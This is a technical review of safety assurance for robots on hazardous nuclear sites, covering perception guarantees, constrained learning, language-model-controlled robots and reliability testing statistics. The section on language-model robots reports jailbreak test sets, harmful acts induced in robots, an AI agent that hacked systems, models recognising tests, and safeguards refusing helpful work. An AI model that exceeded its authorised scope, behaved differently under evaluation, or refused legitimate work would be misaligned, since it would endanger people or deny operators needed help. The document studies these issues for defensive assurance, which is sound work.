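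The 99% is also an average over all images. Suppose that 1% of the images show crouching workers, and that the range is correct for only half of those but for 99.5% of the rest. The overall figure is still just over 99%. The developer can calibrate separately for crouching workers, but that requires enough images of them. A guarantee of 99.99% requires at least 9,999 images, and 9,999 frames from one video of one worker would not be enough because they are not independent examples.

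*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) applied the method, at 99.99%, to predicting the region a person near a robot might occupy. It enlarged each region to allow for movement at up to 2 m/s. On recordings of people moving, the median region had 7.6 times less volume than one based on the international standard ISO 13855, so a robot could work closer to people. The calculated rate of dangerous failures was below the SIL 2 limit of one in a million per hour. A version that assumed a bell-shaped distribution of errors exceeded that limit. The calculation assumes that somebody is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of each operating hour, and it would need new data for people in bulky suits.

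Narrower ranges make the method more useful but not more reliable. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) cut the width of an object detector's ranges from 102 to 51 pixels, but coverage stayed at 90%, so up to one range in ten could still be wrong. If the network misses a person entirely, there is no estimate to put a range around.

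### A second sensor of a different kind

A second sensor can detect people the camera network misses, as long as its weaknesses differ from the camera's. A second sensor can help a runtime monitor in the same way.

| Condition | Camera | Laser scanner | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Needs a lamp | Works | Works |
| Dust in the air | Loses contrast and detail | May report the dust as an object, or miss what is behind it | Fine dust usually has little effect |
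| Radiation damage | Speckled or darkened images, then failure | Electronics may fail | Electronics may fail |
| Awkward materials | A drum and a suit of the same colour look alike | The beam may pass through clear plastic | Soft clothing may absorb the sound |

Even sensors that share no parts can fail at the same time. Suppose the camera network misses one person in 100 and the scanner one in 1,000. If the misses were independent, both would miss only one person in 100,000. But suppose all the scanner's misses happen in heavy dust, which is present 1% of the time. In that dust, the scanner misses one person in ten and the camera network one in two. Both would then miss one person in 2,000 overall, 50 times as many. The developer therefore has to test both sensors in the same dust, and after the same radiation dose, rather than multiply figures from separate data sheets.

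### Training a policy to respect a safety limit

A learned policy that steers the robot has the same problems as a perception network, but developers can build a safety limit into its training. *Learning Fast, Tool aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (2025) describes constrained training, which maximizes the policy's reward while keeping a measure of expected collisions below a threshold. A penalty for collisions does not set such a limit, because the policy may still learn to collide when doing so increases its total reward.

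The way the developer counts that cost matters. Suppose one policy hits a drum on one patrol in 100 and pushes it for 100 time steps, while another brushes a drum for a single step on every patrol. Both average one collision step per patrol, but the former collides on 1% of patrols and the latter on all of them. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore extended an existing method so that it can limit the probability of any collision during a run:

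P(the robot stays within the safe set throughout the run) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the permitted chance of leaving it. They proved that, with high probability, training keeps any violation of this limit small, provided that the policy starts out safe and each update uses enough simulated runs.

Mestres and colleagues' formula requires about 260,000 runs for each update to estimate the chance of a collision to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence across 1,000 updates. A further condition grows with the number of parameters in the policy and can be much stricter. The team trained policies in simulation and ran them without further training on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone, which flew between waypoints without colliding. They acknowledge that this practical version does not meet some of the theory's assumptions. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the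 method can produce policies for real robots, but the proof does not cover the robots they tested.

Training a robot to avoid obstacles can also make it less likely to reach its goal. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) used an extra reward term for obstacle avoidance instead of a constraint. Over 30 training runs, the final collision rate was 0.0%, compared with 4.0% without the term. But the policy reached its goal only 93.5% of the time. Most of its failures were at the far edge of the area, where it reached 84% of the goals, compared with 99% for the policy without the term. An inspection robot that behaved the same way would avoid hitting drums but regularly fail to inspect those at the far end.

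*SAGE* (2026) combined safety-aware training with a runtime filter for robots that carry a load together. With ordinary training and no filter, the robots were in collision for 127.5 of every 1,000 time steps and completed 67.3% of their tasks. Adding the filter reduced collisions to 1.9 steps in 1,000 but also lowered success to 59.3%. With both safety-aware training and the filter, collisions fell to 0.5 steps in 1,000 and success rose to 71.0%. The policy had learned to work within the filter's limits, so the filter caused fewer task failures.

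If the example robot made ten decisions a second, 0.5 collision steps in 1,000 would still mean one about every three minutes. The robots in *SAGE* also dropped their load in 20.8% of runs, down from 37.4% with the filter alone. If the load were a container of radioactive waste, the drops could matter more than the collisions, and a limit on collisions would not prevent drops.

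## Robots that take instructions through language models

The developer of a network that only recognises drums can list what it should get right. Some newer robots use large general-purpose models that take instructions in ordinary language and determine the robot's movements. Epoch AI, a research institute, reported in 2026 that large pretrained models had become the default for robots that handle objects. On a hazardous site, an operator could use such a robot to deal with a problem nobody had planned for, such as a ladder that has fallen across an aisle. But this flexibility makes it much harder to list what the robot might do.

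### From words and pixels to movement

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes an instruction and a camera image and outputs commands for a robot's motors. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has learned from huge numbers of web pages and pictures to answer questions about images. According to *Uncertainty-Calibrated Safety Gating for Vision–Language–Action Manipulation Under Domain Shift*, Google DeepMind's RT-2 established the approach. RT-2's developers trained a vision-language model further on robot data until it could output movements as well as words.

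Suppose the operator of the nuclear store fits an arm to the example robot and tells it to put a container on the bottom shelf. A model like RT-2 would handle the instruction roughly as follows, with figures assumed for illustration.

1. Software splits the instruction into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the image into small patches. It turns each of them into a list of numbers.
2. The network combines these numbers and calculates a probability for every token that could come next, as a chatbot does when it writes.
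3. Some tokens stand for movements. If 256 of them divide the range from 5 cm backward to 5 cm forward, each covers about 0.4 mm, and the 200th moves the hand 2.8 cm forward. Six more tokens set the sideways and vertical movement, the three angles of the hand, and the grip.
4. The arm moves, the camera takes a new image, and the process repeats until the container is on the shelf.

No step in this loop checks a written rule about containers or shelves. The robot's movements depend on the network's parameters. OpenVLA, an open-source model trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes, has 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the photograph classifier VGG-16. Even for VGG-16, the verification tools could prove only robustness.

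Google DeepMind divides the work of controlling a robot between two models. The planning model, described in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), follows live video, breaks a task into steps and passes each step to a vision-language-action model or other control software. In one demonstration, it directed a Spot, the type of robot used at Sellafield, to fetch a snack. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), a humanoid robot told to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf" walked to a table, picked up the can and carried it to the shelves.

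### One instruction in two rooms

The instruction "put the container on the bottom shelf with the others" is harmless in a training room where the containers hold water. In a store for fissile material, where containers must be kept apart, it could cause a criticality, a chain reaction that can start when too much of the material is close together. The robot's arm would make the same movements in both rooms, and the camera images might look almost identical. The site's inventory records what the containers hold, but the robot can't use it unless somebody connects the two.

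A hazard analyst might not have thought of this instruction. If the planner consists of written rules, the analyst can list every option at each decision point, as the SACE method requires. No such list exists for a robot that accepts ordinary language. Even ten verbs, 50 objects and 50 places make 25,000 instructions and 625 million sequences of two, far more than anyone could analyse one by one.

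The robot may also attempt far more tasks than it can do well. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* points out that the developers had specifically trained the model for every task in its launch video. In tests by the AI company Anthropic, even a chat model with no robotics training could sometimes pick up a plate and set it on a stove. Unlike a conventional program, which rejects any command that isn't on its list, one of these models may act on an unfamiliar instruction even if it can't carry it out well.

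### Why chatbot safeguards do not carry over

Chatbot developers use alignment methods to train models to do what people intend and to refuse harmful requests. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran et al., 2026), published in *Science Robotics*, argues that robots need more than this.

According to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), a chatbot can usually treat a request for bomb-making instructions as dangerous in any conversation. A robot also receives requests, such as to pour hot water, that are reasonable in one situation and dangerous in another. Barez's *AI robots can go rogue* (2026) explains that the tilt, flow and path of the kettle can be the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A filter that examines only the words of the request can't distinguish these cases.

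Robey and colleagues argue that robots can inherit the weaknesses of the language models that control them. Researchers have induced such robots to attempt harmful acts. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but may not have time to stop a robot's dangerous movement, and the effects of that movement may be irreversible.

Chatbots also have to deal with context, so the contrast with them is a little too sharp. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, for example, describes training a model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. But much of what a chatbot needs to know is in the conversation or the user's account. On a hazardous site, the important facts may be in neither the instruction nor the image, since a camera can't detect radiation or see inside a sealed container. The argument is therefore stronger for a nuclear store than for a kitchen.

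Robey and colleagues recommend three defences: clearer written rules for the model, safety checks at several stages of the robot's software, and training data that include information about safety. Several of them also worked on *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichadran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), which tests a way for a robot to take context into account. For example, a robot should behave differently in a hallway when it is crowded than when it is empty. The system uses a vision-language model to decide which parts of the scene are unsafe, and a filter then changes any command that would send the robot into those areas.

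In one real-world experiment, the robot had to recognise that a line of cones marked a prohibited area. The system performed nearly as well as an idealised version given the right answers, and Ravichandran and colleagues report that it did much better than a filter based on geometry alone. This is good evidence that a model can use visible warnings. A nuclear site could mark more of its hazards, for instance by painting "one container only" on a shelf, but the robot would still depend on the model to interpret the sign correctly.

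### Written rules and training to refuse

Some developers give a robot a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language placed at the start of the model's prompt. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) notes that roboticists said in 2009 that they couldn't program Asimov's laws because the laws were in English. Language models have removed that obstacle. For the store, a rule could be "Never put a container within 50 cm of another container". The site's specialists would set the distance.

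A rule in the prompt influences the model's output but does not physically limit the arm. The rules may also lead to poor judgements. In the same study, answers given under one constitution matched human judgements 68.7% of the time, and automatic amendments raised the figure to 80.6%.

Developers also train the models on questions about safety. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) trained models to write out their reasoning about a robot's physical limits before answering. The trained versions did better on these tasks than all the leading general models in the comparison.

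Training a model to refuse can make it less useful. In two case studies of models that generate forceful robot movements, Xie, Rice and Correll (2025), in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, found that safeguards reduced helpful as well as harmful contact with people's bodies. This could be a serious problem in a nuclear store, where most instructions involve something dangerous. If a model refuses to touch a leaking container, a person may have to handle it instead.

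Software agents, language models that carry out tasks on computers, provide limited evidence of how well training restrains such models. In an article on Google's robots, WIRED mentions an unreleased OpenAI agent that hacked several systems in 2026. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope, and that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI adds that models may recognise when they are being tested.

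These systems' failures suggest that training can reduce unauthorised behaviour without eliminating it, so a site's operator should not rely on training alone to keep a robot within its permitted tasks. Because the systems were not robots, we cannot use their failures to estimate how often a robot arm would disobey an instruction.

### Tests of physical common sense

ASIMOV-2.0, from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed published test of whether models recognise physical danger. Jindal and colleagues used AI to turn accident reports from American hospitals and lists of robots' physical limits into written scenarios, images and short videos, then had people label the answers. None of the tests used a robot. The results below are from September 2025.

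| Material | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 319 written scenarios | Choose the most likely injury from four options | 92.3% correct, averaged over three leading models |
| The same written scenarios | Judge how a proposed action would affect the risk | 74% correct at best |
| 287 generated videos | Identify the last moment when a robot could prevent the injury | Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second of people's answers in 56% of videos |
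| 164 generated images | Point to objects that the robot could handle within its stated limits | The models pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models were better at recognising a danger in writing than at judging what to do about it. Timing errors also matter more on a moving robot. If the example robot brakes half a second late at top speed, it travels 0.5 m further than the 0.7 m it normally needs to stop.

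Jindal and colleagues removed scenarios on which their human raters disagreed. This makes the scoring fairer but removes some of the hardest decisions. Hospital accident reports are also unlikely to cover the spacing of fissile material, so a high score would be weak evidence that a robot would make the right decision about the container on the shelf.

Models have improved since then. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 did better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people. In a test on a humanoid robot, it also stopped the robot when somebody was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear, but their announcement gives no failure rate for this test. A newer benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe steps, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

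In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 and released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of disguised unsafe requests. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) reports that the supervising language model resisted 99.5% of them, up from 82% for the earlier system. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, citing Ars Technica, gives 98.8% and 73.5%. Neither article explains why the two sets of figures differ, and both sets come from the company, without outside verification.

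Neither figure can support a SIL claim, because the prompts are not a representative sample of what the robot's operators will ask. Someone trying to misuse the robot could also keep repeating whatever request worked. If the figures were treated as failure rates for a safety function with rare demands, 0.5% would be within the range for SIL 2, while 1.2% would only be good enough for SIL 1.

Infobae also reports that safe completion of tasks rose by 43% when people were nearby, but gives no starting rate. That could mean a rise from 50% to about 72%, or from 65% to about 93%. An assessor needs to know the new rate and what happened in the unsafe runs.

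### Completing the task safely

A robot can complete its task and still act dangerously on the way. For example, a robot arm might swing a container over a worker's head before putting it on the correct shelf. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checks for this by applying safety rules to each entire simulated run. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) summarises the results. Models that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks still behaved unsafely in 18% to 28% of runs. In a set of simulated kitchen tasks, models broke at least one safety rule in 38% to 56% of successful runs.

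Results from real robots are harder to find. *When the World Is the Test Suite* also describes an evaluation in which a leading general model controlled a real robot's hand directly. The researchers stopped the tests after unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

Robocurve, a company that tests AI models on physical robots, found that robots exceeded its accepted risk threshold in 27% of tests. The figure rose to 88% when the camera images were blurred, according to Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*. These percentages depend on the tasks Robocurve chose, so they are not accident rates. The increase still matters for hazardous sites, where dust or radiation can degrade a camera.

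### The case for using a model under an independent safety system

A language model could help keep people out of dangerous areas. If a ladder falls across an aisle, an operator could describe the problem and let the robot find a way to move the ladder. Supporters of this approach accept that the model will make mistakes and rely on other parts of the robot to limit the damage.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues that even a well-trained model may fail in an unfamiliar situation. If safety depends entirely on the model's training, nothing else can block the unsafe action. Barez also wants protection that works when the AI is wrong, and suggests a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter.

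The essay *Open questions in physical AI safety* distinguishes action safety, which includes avoiding collisions and excessive force, from decision safety, which means choosing the right action for the situation. Existing methods handle action safety well and mostly work the same way whichever model is in control. The example robot's speed limit and guard would still work if a language model controlled it.

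*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) tested a safety layer that adjusts a model's commands before they reach the robot. The layer kept the robots within their safety limits across a range of tasks, with little loss of performance. However, experts had to write the limits for each task, and this kind of filter can perform much worse around moving hazards, as the shield for vision-language-action models described earlier did.

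The developer can also restrict the model to a library of approved skills. *Agentic LLM-based robotic systems for real-world applications* describes SayCan, in which a language model proposes steps from such a library and a second learned model estimates whether each is feasible. For an inspection robot in a store with 200 drums, the library could contain "photograph" and "measure" commands for each drum, and "wait", "go to the bay" and "return to the charger". With only 403 commands, an assessor could examine the worst result of each.

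Some harmful combinations might remain, such as a long sequence of inspections that drains the battery, but a monitor could check for that without understanding the operator's sentence. This arrangement fits the British regulators' workshop recommendation to assume, when the consequences could be significant, that the AI fails. The safety argument would then depend on the library and the guards, and the model would only make the robot easier to instruct.

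### The case against using one on a hazardous site

An independent guard can stop the arm from hitting a wall, but it may not detect that the arm is putting a container on the wrong shelf. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson point out that existing standards cover injuries from impact but not the later consequences of a robot's actions, such as a chemical release. These consequences are often the main danger on a hazardous site.

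More elaborate safeguards are designed to check the decision too. *Hearing It Right, Doing It Safely* describes RoboGuard, in which a protected language model turns general safety rules into exact constraints for the current scene, and a second stage enforces them. If RoboGuard were given the store's inventory, it might turn "keep fissile containers apart" into a ban on using that shelf. But if the language model misread the inventory, the second stage could perfectly enforce the wrong constraint.

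A simpler program without a language model could look up the container's number and check the spacing. This would be easier to verify, but somebody would have to write a check for every similar hazard. The developer would again have to list the robot's possible tasks in advance, and would lose much of the flexibility that made the model attractive. In many cases a fixed sequence would be enough, as the glovebox team found.

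The supplier's terms are another obstacle. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2*, calls the model "ideal for instructing robots through volatile, hazardous environments". But the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, including anywhere that a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. A developer might argue that guards make the model's role non-critical, but would need the supplier's agreement and could not cite the product page as evidence.

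The supplier does not promise that the robot will stop safely for people either. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this feature of its earlier model as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Gemini Robotics 2.5 also runs on cloud servers, which delays the robot's responses. A smaller model can run on the robot itself, but Google DeepMind (2026) lists as a known weakness its limited ability to handle unfamiliar tasks, which are the tasks a site would most want it for.

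Researchers at King's College London, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Birmingham found that every language model they tested approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The tests used controlled scenarios, not physical robots. The researchers call for independent certification like that in aviation or medicine. According to Lindahl (2025), they also believe a language model should not be the only system controlling a robot where safety is critical.

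The case against free-form instructions is convincing for an arm that moves fissile material, because a plausible mistake could be catastrophic and no guard is known to catch every such mistake. The case is much weaker for an inspection robot that has no arm, chooses only from a short list of commands and has independent protection against collisions. To move the container, a site could let the language model draft a plan, have a conventional program check the spacing, and have a person approve each movement. The robot would no longer be autonomous, but the operator could still give it instructions in ordinary language.

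## What testing can show, and how much of it is needed

Developers rely on testing for things they can prove little about, such as a robot's neural networks, its brakes and the floor it drives on. One failed test shows that a failure is possible, but a run of successes shows only that failures are probably rarer than some limit. That limit depends on the number of trials and how closely they resemble the real work.

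### Counting the trials

The example robot's guard, which brakes when the robot gets too close to a drum, has a target of at most 5 failures in 10,000 demands. A demand occurs only about once a year in the store, so the developer has to create them artificially. On a test floor, a technician could override the navigation software, send the robot towards an empty drum repeatedly, and count every contact as a failure.

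The developer can calculate the number of trials from p, the highest acceptable chance of failure, and C, the confidence they want.

1. A guard that fails with probability p passes one trial with probability 1 − p.
2. It passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
3. The developer wants a guard this poor to have little chance of a perfect run, so (1 − p)ⁿ must be no more than 1 − C.
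4. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

With p = 0.0005 and C = 0.95, the guard must complete 5,990 trials without a failure. (At 95% confidence, dividing 3 by p gives a good approximation.) For 99% confidence, it must complete 9,209. At two minutes per trial, 5,990 trials take about 200 hours, which is tedious but feasible.

The trials must also be independent. If the technician uses 599 different approaches and repeats each one ten times under identical conditions, the repeats may add almost no evidence. The developer would then have only 599 independent trials, enough to claim fewer than 50 failures in 10,000, ten times the target rate.

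Targets expressed as failures per hour are much harder to test. SIL 3 allows at most one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. To show that it meets this limit, one robot would have to run for about 30 million hours, or 3,400 years, without failing. A hundred identical robots would still need 34 years.

### What a single failure does

If the guard fails once in 5,990 trials, the developer can claim only that it fails on fewer than about 8 demands in 10,000, which misses the target. A test plan that allows one failure from the start needs 9,486 trials.

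The developer has to choose the plan before testing begins. Suppose the developer plans for 5,990 trials without a failure, sees one failure, and only then decides to continue to 9,486 trials. A guard that fails on exactly 5 demands in 10,000 now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%, so the developer could no longer claim 95% confidence.

Good guards can fail the test too. A guard that fails on one demand in 10,000 is five times better than the target requires, but it has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 5,990 trials. The longer plan reduces its chance of rejection to about 25%, so a developer who expects a few failures may save time by planning for them.

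Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, point out that engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the old data obsolete. The repair may also introduce a worse fault. Unless the developer has other evidence that the repair is sound, they have to start collecting data again from zero.

### The limits described in 1993

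Two papers from 1993 are the classic statements of what testing cannot show. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce one failure.

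Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined a popular shortcut, in which developers record how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs and extrapolate the trend. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion target. But each bug takes longer to find than the one before, and the last would take about 340,000 years.

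Butler and Finelli calculated that, as an exception, testing is feasible for a system that acts rarely but takes little time to test. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a program that handles ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, while one that handles a single input a day needs about 16 months. The example robot's guard resembles the second program, because the store produces a demand once a year but the technician can create one in two minutes. The robot's navigation software makes decisions all day, so the exception doesn't apply to it.

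The other classic paper, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), gives a simple rule for predicting a program's reliability from its past operation. An observer who has seen a program run for a time t without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should expect only an even chance that it will run for another t without failing. By this rule, a robot that has patrolled safely for 1,000 hours has a 50% chance of safely completing the next 1,000 hours, and a 10% chance of safely completing the next 9,000.

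The faults that remain can cause errors extremely rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. No practical test would find a particular one of those faults, but a program with thousands of them could still fail every year or so.

Both papers concern very demanding targets, and their conclusions do not rule out more modest claims. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He thinks they should measure it where they can, because a developer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

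### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The figure of 5,990 trials does not depend on what the developer knew beforehand. It is the same for a thoroughly analysed guard made of two switches and a relay as for a box of unknown electronics. Bayesian inference can take prior knowledge into account. The assessor starts with a prior, which describes how likely they think each possible failure rate is, and updates it after each trial.

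Nobody can justify a complete prior. An assessor might defend the statement "I am 90% sure that this guard practically never fails", but not a probability for every other failure rate. If the trials produce few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on those probabilities.

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires assessors to state only the prior beliefs they can defend. It considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). The calculation for the guard follows.

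1. The assessor is 90% sure that the guard practically never fails. Call this belief θ, so θ = 0.9.
2. The other 10% could belong to any failure rate. The worst choice is a rate just above the target of 5 in 10,000. A much poorer guard would probably fail during the trials, but one that only just misses the target is hard to tell from a good one.
3. After n trials without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the guard meets the target is at least

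θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ).

4. With p = 0.0005, this reaches 95% after 1,495 trials.

The answer depends strongly on the belief at the start.

| Belief beforehand that the guard practically never fails | Trials without failure needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1,495 |
| 50% | 5,888 |
| 10% | 10,281 |

An assessor who starts with little confidence therefore needs more trials than the 5,990 that the standard method requires. The standard method's 95% confidence describes only the strength of the test evidence, whereas in CBI it means that the assessor is at least 95% sure the guard meets the target.

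The developer needs evidence for a prior belief of 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, proved free of safety faults after long use. If all of n earlier projects succeeded and the assessor knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2). With eight successes out of eight, this is 9/10, so the developer could justify 90% with eight earlier guards of the same design, checked by the same methods, none of which had failed when needed.

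That record would be hard to assemble, since somebody must have watched the eight guards long enough to know that they never failed. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that there is no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are. One can make a good case for similarity when a relay circuit is copied from an earlier robot, but not when a neural network is newly trained. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observed that the expensive analyses used to support claims that accidents will be very rare are often wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about any strong prior.

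Testing can even be pointless if an assessor starts with too little confidence in the system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that, below a certain level of initial confidence, good results eventually reduce the assessor's confidence that the system is reliable enough. The analysis allows for trials that are not independent, so the assessor may take a long run without failures as a sign that the trials keep repeating the same easy case.

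A failure also does more damage when the argument relies on a strong belief. If the guard fails once, we can no longer believe that it practically never fails, and the 1,495-trial argument no longer holds. Zhao and colleagues give an example for self-driving cars. To support a claim of about four deaths per billion miles, with a strong prior, CBI needs about 190 million miles of driving if there have been no deaths, and 3.9 billion if there has been one.

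CBI can make a moderate target easier to reach, but it doesn't remove the limits that Butler and Finelli described. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) warns against reusing one pessimistic prior, because the worst case changes with the claim and the test results, and the assessor has to work it out each time.

### Simulation

Developers usually start with simulation because it is cheap and lets them test dangerous events, such as a worker running out from behind a rack, without hurting anyone. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* notes that large computers can run billions of randomly varied scenarios and repeat any of them exactly, which is hard to do in a laboratory. Self-driving car companies rely heavily on simulation. By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public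 roads and simulated more than 10 billion.

Simulation is good at finding mistakes in the software's logic, such as braking for a worker ahead but not for one approaching from the side. It misses anything its designers left out. If the simulated lidar detects every drum, no number of runs will reveal that the real lidar can miss a drum wrapped in clear plastic.

The difference between simulated and real performance is called the reality gap. The robotic arm for capturing space debris had such a gap, but *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* doesn't say how large it was, so developers can't use this case to estimate the gap for another robot.

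The developer of the example robot could measure the gap between simulation and reality by driving 299 approaches on a real floor and repeating each one in the simulator. If the two results match every time on whether the robot stops before contact, the developer can be 95% confident that they differ on fewer than 1% of such approaches.

This also limits what the simulator can prove. Even after a million perfect simulated runs, the real robot might fail on almost 1% of approaches, which is 20 times the guard's target. To reduce the possible disagreement to 5 in 10,000, the developer would need 5,990 paired runs. If the robot stopped in all of them, the real runs would support the claim without the simulator.

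The true failure rate would probably be much lower than the possible disagreement between simulator and reality, because a simulator can also show failures that would not happen in reality. Simulation can support the prior belief in CBI, which reduces the number of real trials needed. But if a developer adds a million simulated trials to a thousand real ones and puts the total into the formula, the result claims far more than the evidence supports.

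### Searching for scenarios that fail

Most random simulations test easy cases. Scenario search uses software to find hard ones. The software scores each simulated run, for example by the smallest distance between the robot and a worker, then adjusts the conditions that reduced that distance to reduce it further. If the robot stops 40 cm from the worker in one run, the software might try a wetter floor, then a faster worker, until the robot hits somebody or the search runs out of time.

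This approach suits robots that learn their own behaviour. Kolhar (2026), in *We know how to build smarter robots*, argues that a list of test cases no longer works for a robot trained by trial and error, because the robot may do too many different things for a list to cover. Kolhar, who tests humanoid robots at the company Figure AI, recommends large-scale random simulation, environments designed to make the robot fail, and written rules for what it must never do. The article is an opinion piece and reports no experiments.

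Searching for failures can show the developer what to fix, but it does not give a failure rate, because the tests were deliberately run in difficult conditions. Sometimes the developer can correct for this. If the robot fails on 5 of 1,000 simulated approaches in heavy dust, and the real store has heavy dust on 1% of approaches, dust adds about 5 failures per 100,000 approaches overall. The developer needs to know how often the store is dusty to make this correction, and still has to test the robot in clean air separately.

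A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence than it seems, because the software can vary only the conditions that engineers gave it. For example, it will never test a drum wrapped in plastic if nobody made the wrapping a variable. The most useful next step is to take the simulated runs that came closest to failure and repeat them on the real robot. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* similarly recommends simulating the robot at the limits of its abilities and then checking those cases physically.

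### Physical mock-ups

A mock-up is a copy of part of the site, with real racks, drums, lamps and floor paint but no radioactive material. It reveals physical effects that the simulator may have left out, such as wheel slip, glare, trailing cables and a computer that sometimes responds late. The example robot's delay, assumed to be 0.2 s, might rise to 0.35 s when its computer is busy, which would increase its stopping distance from 0.7 m to 0.85 m.

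*An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* suggests that a laboratory for nuclear robots could include obstacles and a radiation source. It also advises developers to state which features of the site the laboratory reproduces well, poorly or not at all. They should also list failures that could happen on the site but not in the laboratory. An assessor can then see which claims still need other evidence.

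Mock-ups are also useful for checking other methods. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a project in which a robot handed table legs to a person. The robot was supposed to let go only if the person was looking in the right direction, had a hand in the right place and was gripping firmly enough. The researchers checked this task with several methods, including formal verification and simulation. If two methods disagree about whether the robot can let go too early, at least one of them misrepresents the robot or the person, an error that might go unnoticed if only one method were used.

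A mock-up is usually cleaner and tidier than the place it represents. Its drums are new, without 40 years of rust, and the test team knows where to stand. Testing in a mock-up is also slow. Even the 5,990 trials of the guard, a practical number, would take 25 eight-hour shifts.

### Trials with inactive material

In an inactive trial, the robot does the whole job with the real tools, procedures and staff, but with a harmless substitute for the radioactive material. The Sellafield swabbing trial used blue chalk as the substitute.

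These trials reveal mistakes that appear only when the robot does the whole job. For example, a robot arm may handle an empty container well but spill powder from a full one. If the powder glows under ultraviolet light, the team can see where it went, then walk in and clean it up. Staff can also practise recovering a broken robot without receiving a radiation dose.

The harmless powder used in an inactive trial doesn't damage cameras, and it may flow or cling differently from the real material. People may also take more risks when they know a spill wouldn't hurt them. A site that counts human intervention as one of its protections therefore can't rely on an inactive trial alone to show how quickly people will step in.

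### Limited use in the real store

Only work in the real store exposes the robot to all of the store's conditions at once. The first patrols can be short and slow, in one aisle, with no workers inside and an operator ready to take over. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes earlier research on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer uses CBI to decide how far each stage of a deployment may go. The risk is small at first, and each stage completed without a failure supports a somewhat longer one.

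Each stage should be short compared with the time the robot has already run without a failure. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, after 100 hours without a failure, and with no other evidence, the robot has a 91% chance of running another 10 hours without a failure but only a 50% chance of running another 100.

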